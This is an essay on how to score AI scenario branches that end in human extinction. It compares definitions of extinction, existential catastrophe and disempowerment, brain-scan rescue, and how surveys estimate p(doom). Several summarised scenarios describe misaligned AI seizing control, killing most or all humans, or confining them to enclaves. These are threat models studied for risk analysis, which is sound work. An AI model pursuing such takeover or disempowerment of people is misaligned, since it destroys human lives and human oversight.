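# Scoring AI development scenarios that end in human extinction

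## Scenario branches, endings and scores

Scenario analysis is the study of several possible futures, so that people can test their plans against more than one. Analysts often draw the possibilities as a tree. Each branch is a path from today to an ending, and each ending gets a score, either a label such as "failure" or a number for use in a calculation. In analyses of advanced AI, some branches end in human extinction, and people disagree about how to score those endings.

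In one branch, a company builds a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its makers or humanity would want. The AI kills everyone on Earth but keeps scans of many of their brains. A million years later, another civilisation finds the scans and uses them to bring humans back. The revived people live well and eventually become very numerous. An analyst could score this branch as a complete failure, a very late success, or something in between, depending partly on what they want the score for.

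### What scenario analysis is for

Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, largely because forecasting has done badly on AI. The group points to a tournament on existential risks in which subject experts and skilled generalist forecasters argued for months but did not converge on the questions about AI. A scenario planner picks some uncertain features of the world, such as the time until very capable AI arrives, assigns each a value, and treats each combination of values as a scenario, without predicting which one will happen.

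A few features are easy to combine into scenarios by hand. Convergence Analysis combines three guesses about when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) will arrive with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. Considering both features together can reveal things that neither shows alone. For example, a slow arrival may look preferable in general, but a fast one might be better if safety turns out to be easy. The number of scenarios grows quickly as features are added. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that listed 14 features with 47 values between them. These combine into 15,116,544 scenarios, which the researchers cut to four by surveying experts and clustering their forecasts with a computer.

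The main use of these scenarios is to test how a given policy fares in each one. They also help to set priorities. Few plans work in every scenario, so the planner has to find out which scenarios are more likely, and that shows which questions are worth forecasting. A scenario can also serve as a warning. Anthropic, an AI company, has written that if making AI safe proves impossible, its work on measuring safety would help it convince others of that. For a warning, it may be enough to know that everyone dies in a branch, but choosing between plans also requires knowing how much worse one ending is than another.

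Some planners start from the endings they want. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, a post in the same group's series, borrows its central term from warfare. A theory of victory consists of a desired outcome, called the endgame, and a strategy for reaching it. For AI, the endgame is "existential security", a state in which the existential risk from AI stays negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future with care. The risk must be negligible because even a 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The post therefore requires an endgame that could be expected to last hundreds or thousands of years, and says it should also leave humanity's options open. The strategy has to be plausible and tell people what to do, which rules out "getting lucky". The post considers three candidate theories: an international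 moratorium on AI beyond some threshold, a single well-controlled AI with the power to enforce security, and a deliberate effort to keep defensive uses of AI ahead of offensive ones.

One reader replied to the post that human extinction could be a theory of victory for people who want machines to take over from us, though the reader did not share that view. The post's requirement that humanity keep its options open seems to exclude extinction, but that exclusion comes from the planner's values. Someone with other values could use the same format, an endgame plus a strategy, and fill it in differently.

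### The event, the aftermath and the plan

An analyst who writes "failure" beside a branch might be answering any of these questions:

- Did all humans die?
- How good is the world that follows?
- Was the plan that led there a good plan?

The answers differ for the branch with the brain scans. All humans died, but what follows is eventually rather good. The plan was still terrible, because the company lost control of its AI and did nothing to bring the rescuers, so the rescue was luck. If the company had deliberately stored the scans where strangers might look, one could at least ask how sensible that precaution was.

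Poor plans can lead to good results in the real world too. Nuclear powers have so far avoided a nuclear war while relying on mutually assured destruction, the threat that any attacker will be destroyed in return. *AI governance needs a theory of victory* argues that this does not amount to existential security, because it works only as long as the nuclear powers behave enough like rational agents. A careful plan can also end badly. Scoring an ending is therefore different from judging the planners, and someone who objects to calling the revival branch a success may really be objecting to the plan.

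A second ambiguity is in the words "complete failure". The complete-failure rule gives every branch with human extinction the lowest score for success, whatever happens afterwards. In practice, that could mean at least three things.

The analyst labels each ending a success or a failure, and every extinction branch counts as a failure. The label does not indicate how bad a failure is, so two analysts can agree on it and still disagree about whether the revived humans' lives have any value.

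An analyst can give extinction a score of zero and use it in an expected value, which is the sum of each ending's probability times its score. The extinction branch then adds nothing to the sum, but a good enough ending on another branch can make up for it. Zero also need not be the lowest score, since an analyst who allows negative scores might put a future of permanent mass torment well below extinction.

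Under a veto, no gain in other branches can offset an added chance of extinction. Rejecting every plan that carries any chance of extinction would probably rule out all plans, including doing nothing. A workable veto either ranks plans by their chance of extinction and uses everything else only to break ties, or sets a limit on the chance of extinction that a plan may carry.

An invented example shows how much these differ. Plan A carries a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an ending worth 100. Plan B carries a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of an ending worth 60. If extinction scores zero, plan A is better, with an expected value of 90 against 57. If a veto puts the lower extinction risk first and uses the value of other endings only to break ties, plan B is better, and it would still be better if plan A's good ending were worth a million. Labelling extinction a complete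 failure, with no further rule, shows that plan B fails half as often but doesn't settle which plan to prefer.

### Extinction, catastrophe and who counts as humanity

Most people, according to Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, understand human extinction to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. The last word causes trouble here. If extinction has to be forever, then a species that comes back after a million years was never extinct, and one could not know at the time of the last death whether extinction had happened. It is more practical to define human extinction as the condition in which no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. On that definition extinction can begin and, at least in principle, end. (If the rescuers run the scans as software and never build any bodies, it does not end, whatever the revived people may think about it.)

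An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential for a good future. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as a threat that intelligent life from Earth will go extinct prematurely or will drastically and permanently lose its prospects of a desirable future. A catastrophe occurs when the threat comes true. Extinction is normally the clearest case. The branch with the brain scans is harder to classify, because everybody dies but most of the potential may survive if the revived humans flourish.

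Permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control over their future for good, is awkward to score. Convergence Analysis lists it as an existential risk, alongside extinction and dystopia. People might live under an AI's surveillance about as comfortably as they do now, or they might live in misery. An analyst who asks only whether everyone died will count both branches as survival. Loose wording adds to the confusion, since the statement that an AI "did not really kill everyone" can describe survivors who lead ordinary lives on Earth or a hard drive full of brain scans that the AI keeps to trade with aliens.

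All these definitions depend on the word "humanity", which philosophers use in different ways, as Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’*. The narrow meaning is *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom uses a much broader one, "Earth-originating intelligent life". The definition Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* falls somewhere between. For them, "human" covers *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological.

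These meanings give different results when an AI has killed everyone. In Bostrom's sense humanity has survived, because the AI is intelligent and comes from Earth. The AI may still have destroyed the prospects for a desirable future, which would make the branch an existential catastrophe without the extinction of humanity. In Greaves and MacAskill's sense the answer depends on whether the AI has moral status comparable to ours and whether a machine that wiped us out can be our descendant. In the narrow sense humanity is extinct. A great deal of value can depend on which meaning is used. In the largest future that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate, a civilisation spread across the Milky Way, there are 10³⁶ future lives without digital minds and 10⁴⁵ with them, a billion times as many.

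In a Salon article (2023), Torres names three of these outcomes. Terminal extinction means our species dies out forever. Final extinction adds that we leave no successors. Normative extinction means we have successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity (consciousness would be an obvious candidate). These distinctions are useful mainly because two people can both oppose "human extinction" and want opposite things. One may want *Homo sapiens* to last, while the other would accept or even welcome its disappearance if the right successors took over.

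### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

People who agree on what extinction is can still disagree about why it is bad. Torres separates the process, Going Extinct, from the state that follows, Being Extinct. Going Extinct in a catastrophe means horrific suffering and the early deaths of about 8 billion people, and Being Extinct means that nobody comes after them. Torres imagines two people who both say that extinction through a pandemic would be bad. One is thinking only of the people who would suffer and die, while the other is also thinking, perhaps mostly, of the future people who would never exist. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that there would be 500 trillion of these future people on Earth alone if humanity lasted another 10 million years.

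The two disagree most clearly about the final death. The first person thinks it adds to the badness just as every earlier death did, and that the badness then levels off. The second thinks the last death makes the catastrophe much worse, because the whole future is lost with it. They would also disagree if everyone freely decided to have no children. Going Extinct might then not be bad at all, but the second person would still see an enormous loss in Being Extinct.

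If rescuers revive humanity a million years later, they cut Being Extinct short but do not prevent Going Extinct, since the killing has already happened. Some would argue, though, that people restored from scans regain part of what they lost by being killed. An analyst's view of which part of extinction is bad will therefore affect how much credit a rescue can earn, which is a separate question from whether the rescue undoes extinction.

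### Rescue, AI successors and four ways to score

A rescue is a later event, caused by someone other than living humans, that restores humans after their destruction. It comes in several kinds:

- *Restoration from backups*: someone uses brain scans or preserved brains to bring back particular people, with their memories.
- *Revival by aliens*: a civilisation from elsewhere restores humans, by whatever means it has.
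- *Re-creation from genetic material*: someone grows new members of *Homo sapiens* from surviving DNA, without the memories of anyone who died.

These possibilities overlap, since aliens might work from backups or from DNA. Genetic material could bring back the species, but only backups could bring back individual people, and even that is uncertain. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, a 2026 post in favour of brain preservation, reports the writer's own surveys. The median neuroscientist gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25% chance of ever reviving the patient. Those answers concern brains that people preserve on purpose, with human medicine still there to attempt the revival. They don't measure how likely an AI would be to keep such records, or whether anyone would retrieve them.

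An AI successor is an AI civilisation that continues after humans are gone. It may be rich, conscious and even admirable, but it differs from a rescue because it doesn't bring any humans back. If the AI that killed humanity later decided to bring humans back, that would also be a rescue.

There are four main positions on how to score such branches. Under the complete-failure rule, the branch with the brain scans gets the lowest score despite the revival. The other three allow graded scoring, which gives different extinction branches different scores. An analyst who grades endings by how much of the future's value is left would count whatever the revived humans go on to achieve, minus the value lost during the million years. One who counts only the harm to people who are alive would count the 8 billion deaths and ignore how many people live later. One who considers replacement by AI a possible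 success would ask what kind of AI it was and what it did during the million years before considering the revival.

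## How published scenario studies and surveys record extinction

These four positions are hard to find in published work on AI because it contains few scores. Most researchers only describe which endings are possible, or ask people how likely they are. They still have to decide how many deaths count as extinction, by what date, and whether anything that happens afterwards matters. They decide these points differently and sometimes leave one open.

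### How many people have to die

The strictest threshold for extinction is that no humans are left alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses this threshold to analyze how AI could bring about the worst outcomes. A catastrophe that kills billions does not count if anyone survives, even if the survivors can no longer have children. Concluding that infertility would lead to extinction requires further assumptions about biology and about what the remaining technology can do.

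Sienicki and Sienicki are strict because they want to keep a plausible claim, that AI could do terrible damage, from being treated as a much stronger one. People live in scattered places, and some depend on modern infrastructure far less than others, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the last survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no probability of their own.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, set a looser threshold. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, though in one passage they write "most or all". Killing just over half of 8 billion people would count as "most" and leave nearly 4 billion alive. They wrote the taxonomy for people who hear that AI might kill everyone and ask how. It sorts omnicides by intent into those that are unintentional and those intended by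 states, institutions, individuals or an AI. A case that fits several categories goes into the earliest one on that list, and a killing counts as intentional even if the killers wanted only some of the victims dead.

A story illustrates each category. In the unintentional one, robots gain legal rights and eventually dominate both the economy and the electorate. Farmland becomes more profitable under solar panels than under crops, and most of the remaining humans starve. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen that kills most humans within months, but keeps a vaccine for its own staff. Some of the vaccinated employees presumably survive, so humans would not be extinct at the end of this story, even though it describes an omnicide.

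Critch and Tsimerman write that preventing all five kinds of omnicide in their taxonomy is logically necessary for human survival, but that is true only if omnicide leaves no survivors. Prevention would not be sufficient either, because the taxonomy leaves out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. They exclude these causes because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. They also set aside solutions, most other ethical problems with AI, and nearly everything about how well things could go. The omission of infertility and falling birth rates matters most for scoring, because an analyst who applies the complete-failure rule needs every branch that ends in extinction.

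Critch and Tsimerman mention as related work AI 2027, a forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues that tells a detailed story about the next few years of AI development. By Critch and Tsimerman's summary, the story reaches a decision point near the end of 2027, after which human extinction may or may not result. A fork like that makes extinction easy to spot, but it doesn't provide a way to score the branch.

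Some expert surveys define catastrophe so broadly that their results don't separate extinction from much smaller harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants answer repeatedly and can revise their views. The experts rated 24 risks and, assuming business as usual, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of them. The examples given of a catastrophic outcome are more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The category therefore includes human extinction, an event that kills just over a million people, and a cyberattack that kills nobody but causes more than $100 billion in losses.

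### Endings in which people survive

Sienicki and Sienicki name two extreme endpoints besides extinction. In the first, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, humans may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. The second, permanent disempowerment, requires that humans have no realistic way to regain influence over where civilisation is going. A diagram of possible outcomes adds a fourth branch for recoverable disruptions and catastrophes. They do not claim that the four branches cover everything.

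One framework uses three measures instead of a single scale of damage. It tracks whether the species survives, what its civilisation can still do, and how much say humans have, and these need not change together. A large, healthy population can be permanently powerless, while a catastrophe with an extraordinary death toll can leave survivors who are able to rebuild. Ranking these cases by deaths would put them in the wrong order for anyone who cares mainly about the long-term future. A description of the damage also cannot show whether it is permanent, because two societies may have lost the same amount while only one has kept the knowledge and organisation it needs to recover.

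This is a good argument against deriving a score directly from the damage. An analyst can still score scenarios by deciding how much political influence is worth compared with survival, but that judgment has to come from the analyst's values.

The endpoints also overlap, since human extinction ends human influence. Suppose that out of 100 equally likely futures, 20 involve a permanent loss of human influence. In 8 of those 20, civilisation also collapses for good, and in 5 of those 8, everyone dies. The chance of at least one bad endpoint is 20%. Adding the three risks gives 33% because it counts some futures two or three times. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.80) treats the three as independent and gives about a 70% chance of avoiding them all, or a 30% risk. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against this multiplication. They also point out that an estimate that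 starts from the probability of a catastrophe will miss futures in which humans lose their influence gradually, without a catastrophe.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, work with just two outcomes. Either humanity survives or AI destroys it. They describe four ways to survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
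- Extremely powerful AIs have goals that do not lead them to destroy us.
- People can reliably detect and disable the AIs that do have such goals.

Humanity needs only one of these to work. "Destroyed" here covers not only extinction but also a drastic reduction of the population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover a loss of control in which AIs hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. A comfortable life under permanent AI rule could therefore count as survival for Cappelen and his co-authors and as one of the three extreme endpoints for Sienicki and Sienicki. Cappelen and colleagues say that their choice of terms makes no substantive difference to their arguments, except that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability, which matters a lot to anyone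 who wants to quote the probability.

*The future of AI*, written for policymakers by the Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each, and none of the ten endings is human extinction. In the worst, "Loss of control", drones assassinate dozens of political and corporate leaders in early 2032. The misaligned AIs behind the attacks have conflicting goals, so they build a single system to pursue a weighted compromise between those goals. This system takes over the Earth and colonises hundreds of star systems. Because some of its predecessors had retained empathy for humanity, it leaves humans a network of safe zones with a combined area about the size of North America. People there live in comfort and perfect health, but they are not allowed to leave. They withdraw into virtual worlds and have few children, and by 2196 only 220 million remain. The system does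 not yet count as an AI successor because humans still exist.

Another ending, "Hot war", stops when the United States warns China that it will treat any further attack on American AI infrastructure as a first strike under its nuclear protocol, so readers do not find out who, if anyone, survives.

These ten endings don't show that extinction is unlikely. CFG started with nine yes-or-no questions about the future of AI, which give 512 combinations. Its researchers discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest, and revised the resulting stories with outside experts. They decided not to assign likelihoods. One question is whether anyone finds a method for aligning very capable AI. CFG included it because misaligned advanced AI would be "an existentially dangerous event", so its researchers had considered extinction, at least as a danger. But an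 analyst who tested a policy only against the published endings would never need a rule for scoring extinction.

The same future can fall into quite different categories depending on the definition. The table applies three of the definitions to the branch with the brain scans, the enclaves of 2196, and an invented case in which an engineered virus kills all but 10,000 people, whose descendants rebuild civilisation within 300 years.

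| Definition | Revival from scans | Enclaves of 2196 | 10,000 survivors who rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment, if humans have no way back | Recoverable catastrophe |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Omnicide | No omnicide, since the population shrinks mainly through low birth rates | Omnicide |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Destruction | Unclear: people keep some personal freedom, but cannot leave, and few remain | Probably survival |

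These verdicts apply the published definitions to cases the papers do not discuss, so a few are debatable. The agreement about the first case depends partly on how far ahead the analyst looks. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, while nine of CFG's endings stop between 2028 and 2032. Critch and Tsimerman set no time limit for their categories, although their stories unfold over a few years. Sienicki and Sienicki let whoever makes an estimate choose the period but require them to state it, because avoiding extinction for a century is different from avoiding it forever.

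### What survey respondents were asked

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, who worded the question about extinction in several ways. In one version, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median among the 1,321 researchers who answered this version was 5%, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

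The question combines two endings, so readers cannot tell how much probability a researcher gave to each. One researcher who wrote 5% might have meant a 5% chance that everyone dies, while another might have meant a 0.1% chance of that and a 4.9% chance that humans survive without power. The complete-failure rule would apply to all of the first researcher's 5% but to only 0.1 percentage points of the second's. The question also doesn't specify a date.

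Small changes to the question make the answers still harder to compare. The same 2026 paper reports how the audience of a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median, and the mean was 50.5%, about three times theirs. Part of the gap is surely because people who attend an event about existential risk are more worried than most. But the organisers had also added a qualification containing the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank space for a number, and asked more than two years later, after considerable progress in AI. The paper lists all of these as likely reasons for the gap, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

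*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question, averaging five runs for each model. The models learned from what people have written on the subject, so their answers are hard to treat as independent evidence about the risk. The answers also combine extinction with disempowerment, as did those of the researchers surveyed in 2023.

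### Why figures for "p(doom)" cannot be compared

People often give such estimates as a single number called "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Cappelen and colleagues use the term for the chance that AI destroys humanity, using "destroys" broadly. They suggest "P(gloom)" for the chance of a catastrophe that kills millions or more. Others who use "p(doom)" seldom say which outcomes they are counting.

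Estimates of extinction risk may not be directly comparable, because they can cover different periods or assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% and gave no time horizon in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

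Williams's 70% estimate is conditional, so it does not show that he is more pessimistic than Irving. Suppose, for illustration, that someone with the same conditional estimate thought regulation or a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%. Their overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. That is lower than Irving's 50%, although it covers only three years and Irving's figure might cover centuries.

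Different endings cause a worse problem, because they can make one person's beliefs produce several values of p(doom). Imagine a forecaster who expects the following:

- 4%: everyone dies and nothing of value follows.
- 3%: everyone dies and a flourishing AI civilisation follows.
- 1%: everyone dies and someone later brings humans back.
- 5%: humans live on but can no longer make meaningful choices.
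- 7%: humans live freely enough in private, under permanent AI rule.
- 80%: humans stay in charge.

The forecaster's beliefs stay the same, but their p(doom) ranges from 4% to 20% depending on how doom is defined. If someone asks how likely AI is to kill everyone, the forecaster should say 8%. Their p(doom) is 13% under Cappelen and colleagues' definition, and 20% under Sienicki and Sienicki's three endpoints, because those include the loss of political influence. It is 4% if doom means only futures in which everyone dies and nothing worthwhile follows.

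Two people can both give an estimate of 10% when one expects an AI to kill everyone and the other expects people to become slowly irrelevant while machines look after them. They would probably want different policies. A person's estimate can also stay at 10% while the scenario behind it changes, for example if they stop believing that an AI will wipe us out and start to worry about a war fought by machines. The estimate also doesn't show whether whatever replaced us would be worth anything. Some people think that hardly matters once everyone is dead, but for others it could decide which risks are worth taking.

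An estimate would be usable for scoring if it gave a probability for each ending, a date, and the conditions it assumes. These details can't be recovered from a p(doom) figure alone. With them, an analyst could apply any of the rival scores to each ending and see how the results changed.

### What the definitions leave open about rescue

None of these definitions is equivalent to the complete-failure rule, because they describe what happened without scoring it. They are also little help in determining whether a rescue changes the recorded outcome.

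Sienicki and Sienicki come closest to addressing it. They define two of their endpoints, collapse and disempowerment, as permanent, so a later recovery would show that the endpoint had never occurred. Their definition of extinction doesn't require permanence, so on a literal reading the branch with the brain scans contains an extinction whatever the rescuers do.

It is less clear whether a scenario in which humans are revived after extinction also contains an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki classify extinction as existential on the stated assumption that it would also eliminate humanity's prospects. They add that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification. They are referring to descendants and other successors, but revived humans seem to require the same revision.

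Critch and Tsimerman categorize an omnicide by who meant to kill. Reviving the victims later would not change the category, because they were still killed. The category also doesn't depend on how valuable an AI successor is. Their starvation story ends with robots that have legal rights and run their own economy, and it would be the same kind of omnicide whether or not those robots were conscious.

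Cappelen and colleagues do not say whether their framework should take a rescue into account, though it could. They treat the four ways to survive as layers of protection and ask how likely each is to work if the ones before it have failed. If each had a 50% chance, the probability of destruction would be 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Adding a fifth layer for a 20% chance of rescue would lower that to 5%. But the original four layers all work by preventing the destruction, while a rescue happens after it. Cappelen and colleagues define survival as lasting into the far future. If AI killed everyone in 2040 and someone restored humanity in 2500, there would be humans in the far future, but it would be odd to say that humanity had survived.

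Survey respondents have to decide for themselves whether temporary extinction counts. The phrase "similarly permanent" in the 2023 question suggests that whoever wrote it assumed extinction is permanent. A researcher who expects the AI to keep brain scans, and someone to use them to revive people, could exclude those futures because the extinction would be temporary, or include them because everyone would have died. The answer is a single percentage, so readers can't tell which the researcher did.

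In practice, a study's time horizon often determines how extinction is recorded. If the study stops in 2032, or even after a few thousand years, a rescue after a million years comes too late to affect its record. The branch is recorded as an extinction with nothing after it, just as under the complete-failure rule, although nobody has argued for that rule or perhaps even considered it. To give the rescue any credit, an analyst would have to extend the branch by a million years, far beyond the period that any of these researchers try to describe.

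## The case for counting every extinction as complete failure

Many studies treat extinction as the end of a branch only because they stop before a rescue could happen. Under the complete-failure rule, analysts would deliberately treat extinction as final, however far ahead they look. Few writers state such a rule, though some come close. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, wrote in response to a survey about resilience that all other resilience efforts are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct", which implies a very low score for extinction. But he was arguing for an international ban on more powerful AI systems, and he did not discuss branches in which someone brings humans back.

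Anyone defending the rule that every extinction counts as complete failure has to borrow arguments that people mostly made for other purposes. These arguments concern the value of the future, the inability of the dead to act, who deserves credit for a rescue, and how good planners work.

### What the last 1% adds

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

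With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion and the second about 80 million more, so the number of deaths can't explain Parfit's view. The important difference is that the survivors of the first war could have descendants. Parfit pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a day, civilisation so far would take up a fraction of a second.

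Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the loss of the happiness that future people could have had. Others care little about the sum of happiness and more about science, art and progress towards a just world, but the highest achievements of those kinds probably lie in the future too. Parfit (2017) still held this view decades later, and rejected the principle that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for nobody. Philosophers still argue about what justifies this view. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, concludes that the philosopher Jeff McMahan's two most compelling arguments for it don't quite succeed.

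### Whether other people agree with Parfit

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about most people. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked them in the expected order then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted anyone who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

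The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. This also made it easier to agree with him. In deaths alone, the comparison is between 80% of the population and 20%, rather than 99% and 1%, so less concern for the future is needed to outweigh the difference.

The researchers used four other versions of the question to test why people answer as they do. One replaced the people with zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The fourth described that future as very long and "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The main British sample had 1,251 participants and the American one 855. The researchers also put the plain question and the fourth version to 196 Oxford students, and to 71 people who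 named reducing existential risk as their top cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
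| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit guessed right about most people, at least when nobody prompts them. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate suffering and overlook the long-term consequences. The results mostly fit this explanation, although the sterility version made no statistically significant difference in the American sample. Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to agree with Parfit. The researchers suggest that more people might agree with him if they reflected, but this correlation can't establish that.

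The figures give the complete-failure rule only limited support, for two reasons. First, the percentages exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, about a third of the Oxford students who got the plain question. Including them lowers the 37% to 24%. Second, participants who read about the very good future also read that, after extinction, "no humans will ever live anymore", so they were judging permanent extinction and weren't asked about a temporary one.

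Nobody outside the original team seems to have repeated the three-outcome test, but Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) ran later surveys on related questions in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese participants said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. In one American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But another American sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. So readers who see a branch labelled "complete failure" may take the label to mean something very different from what Parfit meant.

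### If the future comes back

Parfit's argument gives the complete-failure rule less support if humans are later revived. On his view, extinction is much worse than near-extinction because it ends a history that might have lasted another billion years. In the branch with the brain scans, the revival comes after a million years. If the revived humans then have the long history that Parfit hoped for, the AI has killed 8 billion people and wasted 0.1% of the available future. By his reasoning, this is more like the war that leaves survivors than the war that kills everyone.

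A defender can reply that an analyst should score extinction by what normally follows, which is no human history at all. If the chance of a rescue is one in a thousand, and the rescued future is no better than the one humanity lost, extinction branches keep at most a thousandth of the future's value on average. Rounding that to zero will seldom change a decision. I think that is right, but it makes the rule an approximation that depends on rescue being very unlikely. The reply also doesn't cover a branch in which the scenario states that the rescue happens. The future continues there, so the defender needs another reason to call the ending a complete failure.

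Bostrom based a practical rule, Maxipok, on the size of the future. Under this rule, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Like the complete-failure rule, Maxipok sorts endings into two groups, but it could class permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe and the branch with the brain scans as an OK outcome. Bostrom therefore isn't a clear supporter of the complete-failure rule.

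MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object in *Against Maxipok* that maximizing the chance of an OK outcome makes sense only if possible futures cluster near two extremes. Forethought, the research group that published their essay, illustrates the problem with a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, humanity should accept this government if the authoritarian future still counts as OK. But if a full future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the status quo has an expected value of 99 and the world government 95. An analyst can avoid this mistake and still count every extinction as complete failure by giving extinction a score of zero and grading the futures in which people survive.

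### The dead cannot correct a mistake

After a disaster with survivors, people can find out what went wrong, remove the leaders who caused it and try something else. The 10,000 survivors of an engineered virus would be in a terrible position, but they would still make the decisions. After an extinction, no humans are left to decide, so if another civilisation finds the brain scans, its members choose whether to revive anyone, how many people to revive, whether to give them bodies and what laws they will live under. Nobody can refuse these terms on humanity's behalf. A revived person might object later, but the rescuers would decide whether to act on the objection.

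A happy rescue is less likely than it may look on a scenario tree, because the rescuers must be able to restore humans and must also want roughly what those humans would want. A civilisation that revived people for study or display would meet the definition of a rescue, even if those people wouldn't want to live that way.

But a scenario can stipulate kind rescuers who revive everyone whose scan survived, hand over the historical records and leave. The revived humans could then correct their mistakes and try again, perhaps with more freedom than the survivors of a nuclear war would have. If extinction is a complete failure because humans lose these abilities, the rescue undoes much of that loss.

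A defender can say that the revived humans owe their freedom to strangers who could have withheld it. A planner today cannot know who will find the scans, so this is a strong reason to prefer almost any disaster with survivors, but a weaker reason to give the lowest score to an ending in which the strangers have already granted that freedom.

Permanent disempowerment is harder for this argument to handle. People living under an AI they can never remove also can't correct their civilisation's mistake or refuse the AI's terms. The best answer is that living people can find out whether their loss of control is permanent. If they have a 2% chance of regaining control each century, an analyst who calls the loss permanent has about an 18% chance of being proved wrong within a thousand years (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The dead can't bring about their own recovery. But if the loss of control is permanent, an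 analyst who relies on irreversibility should score it about as low as extinction, or explain what else makes being alive better.

### Who earns the credit

The rescue in the branch with the brain scans was luck, and a defender of this view can argue that a plan deserves no credit for luck. If two companies follow the same reckless plan and aliens restore humanity in only one branch, scoring that company's plan higher would reward the company for something it neither caused nor foresaw.

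Leaving out such a rescue usually does little harm to a comparison between plans. Let *p* be the chance of extinction, *r* the chance of a rescue after extinction, *V* the value of a future without extinction, and *S* the value of a future after a rescue. If an unrescued extinction is worth zero, the expected value of a plan is (1 − *p*)*V* + *prS*, which equals *V* − *p*(*V* − *rS*). As long as *rS* is smaller than *V*, a lower *p* is better. An analyst comparing plans that differ only in their chance of extinction can therefore ignore the rescue and still rank them correctly.

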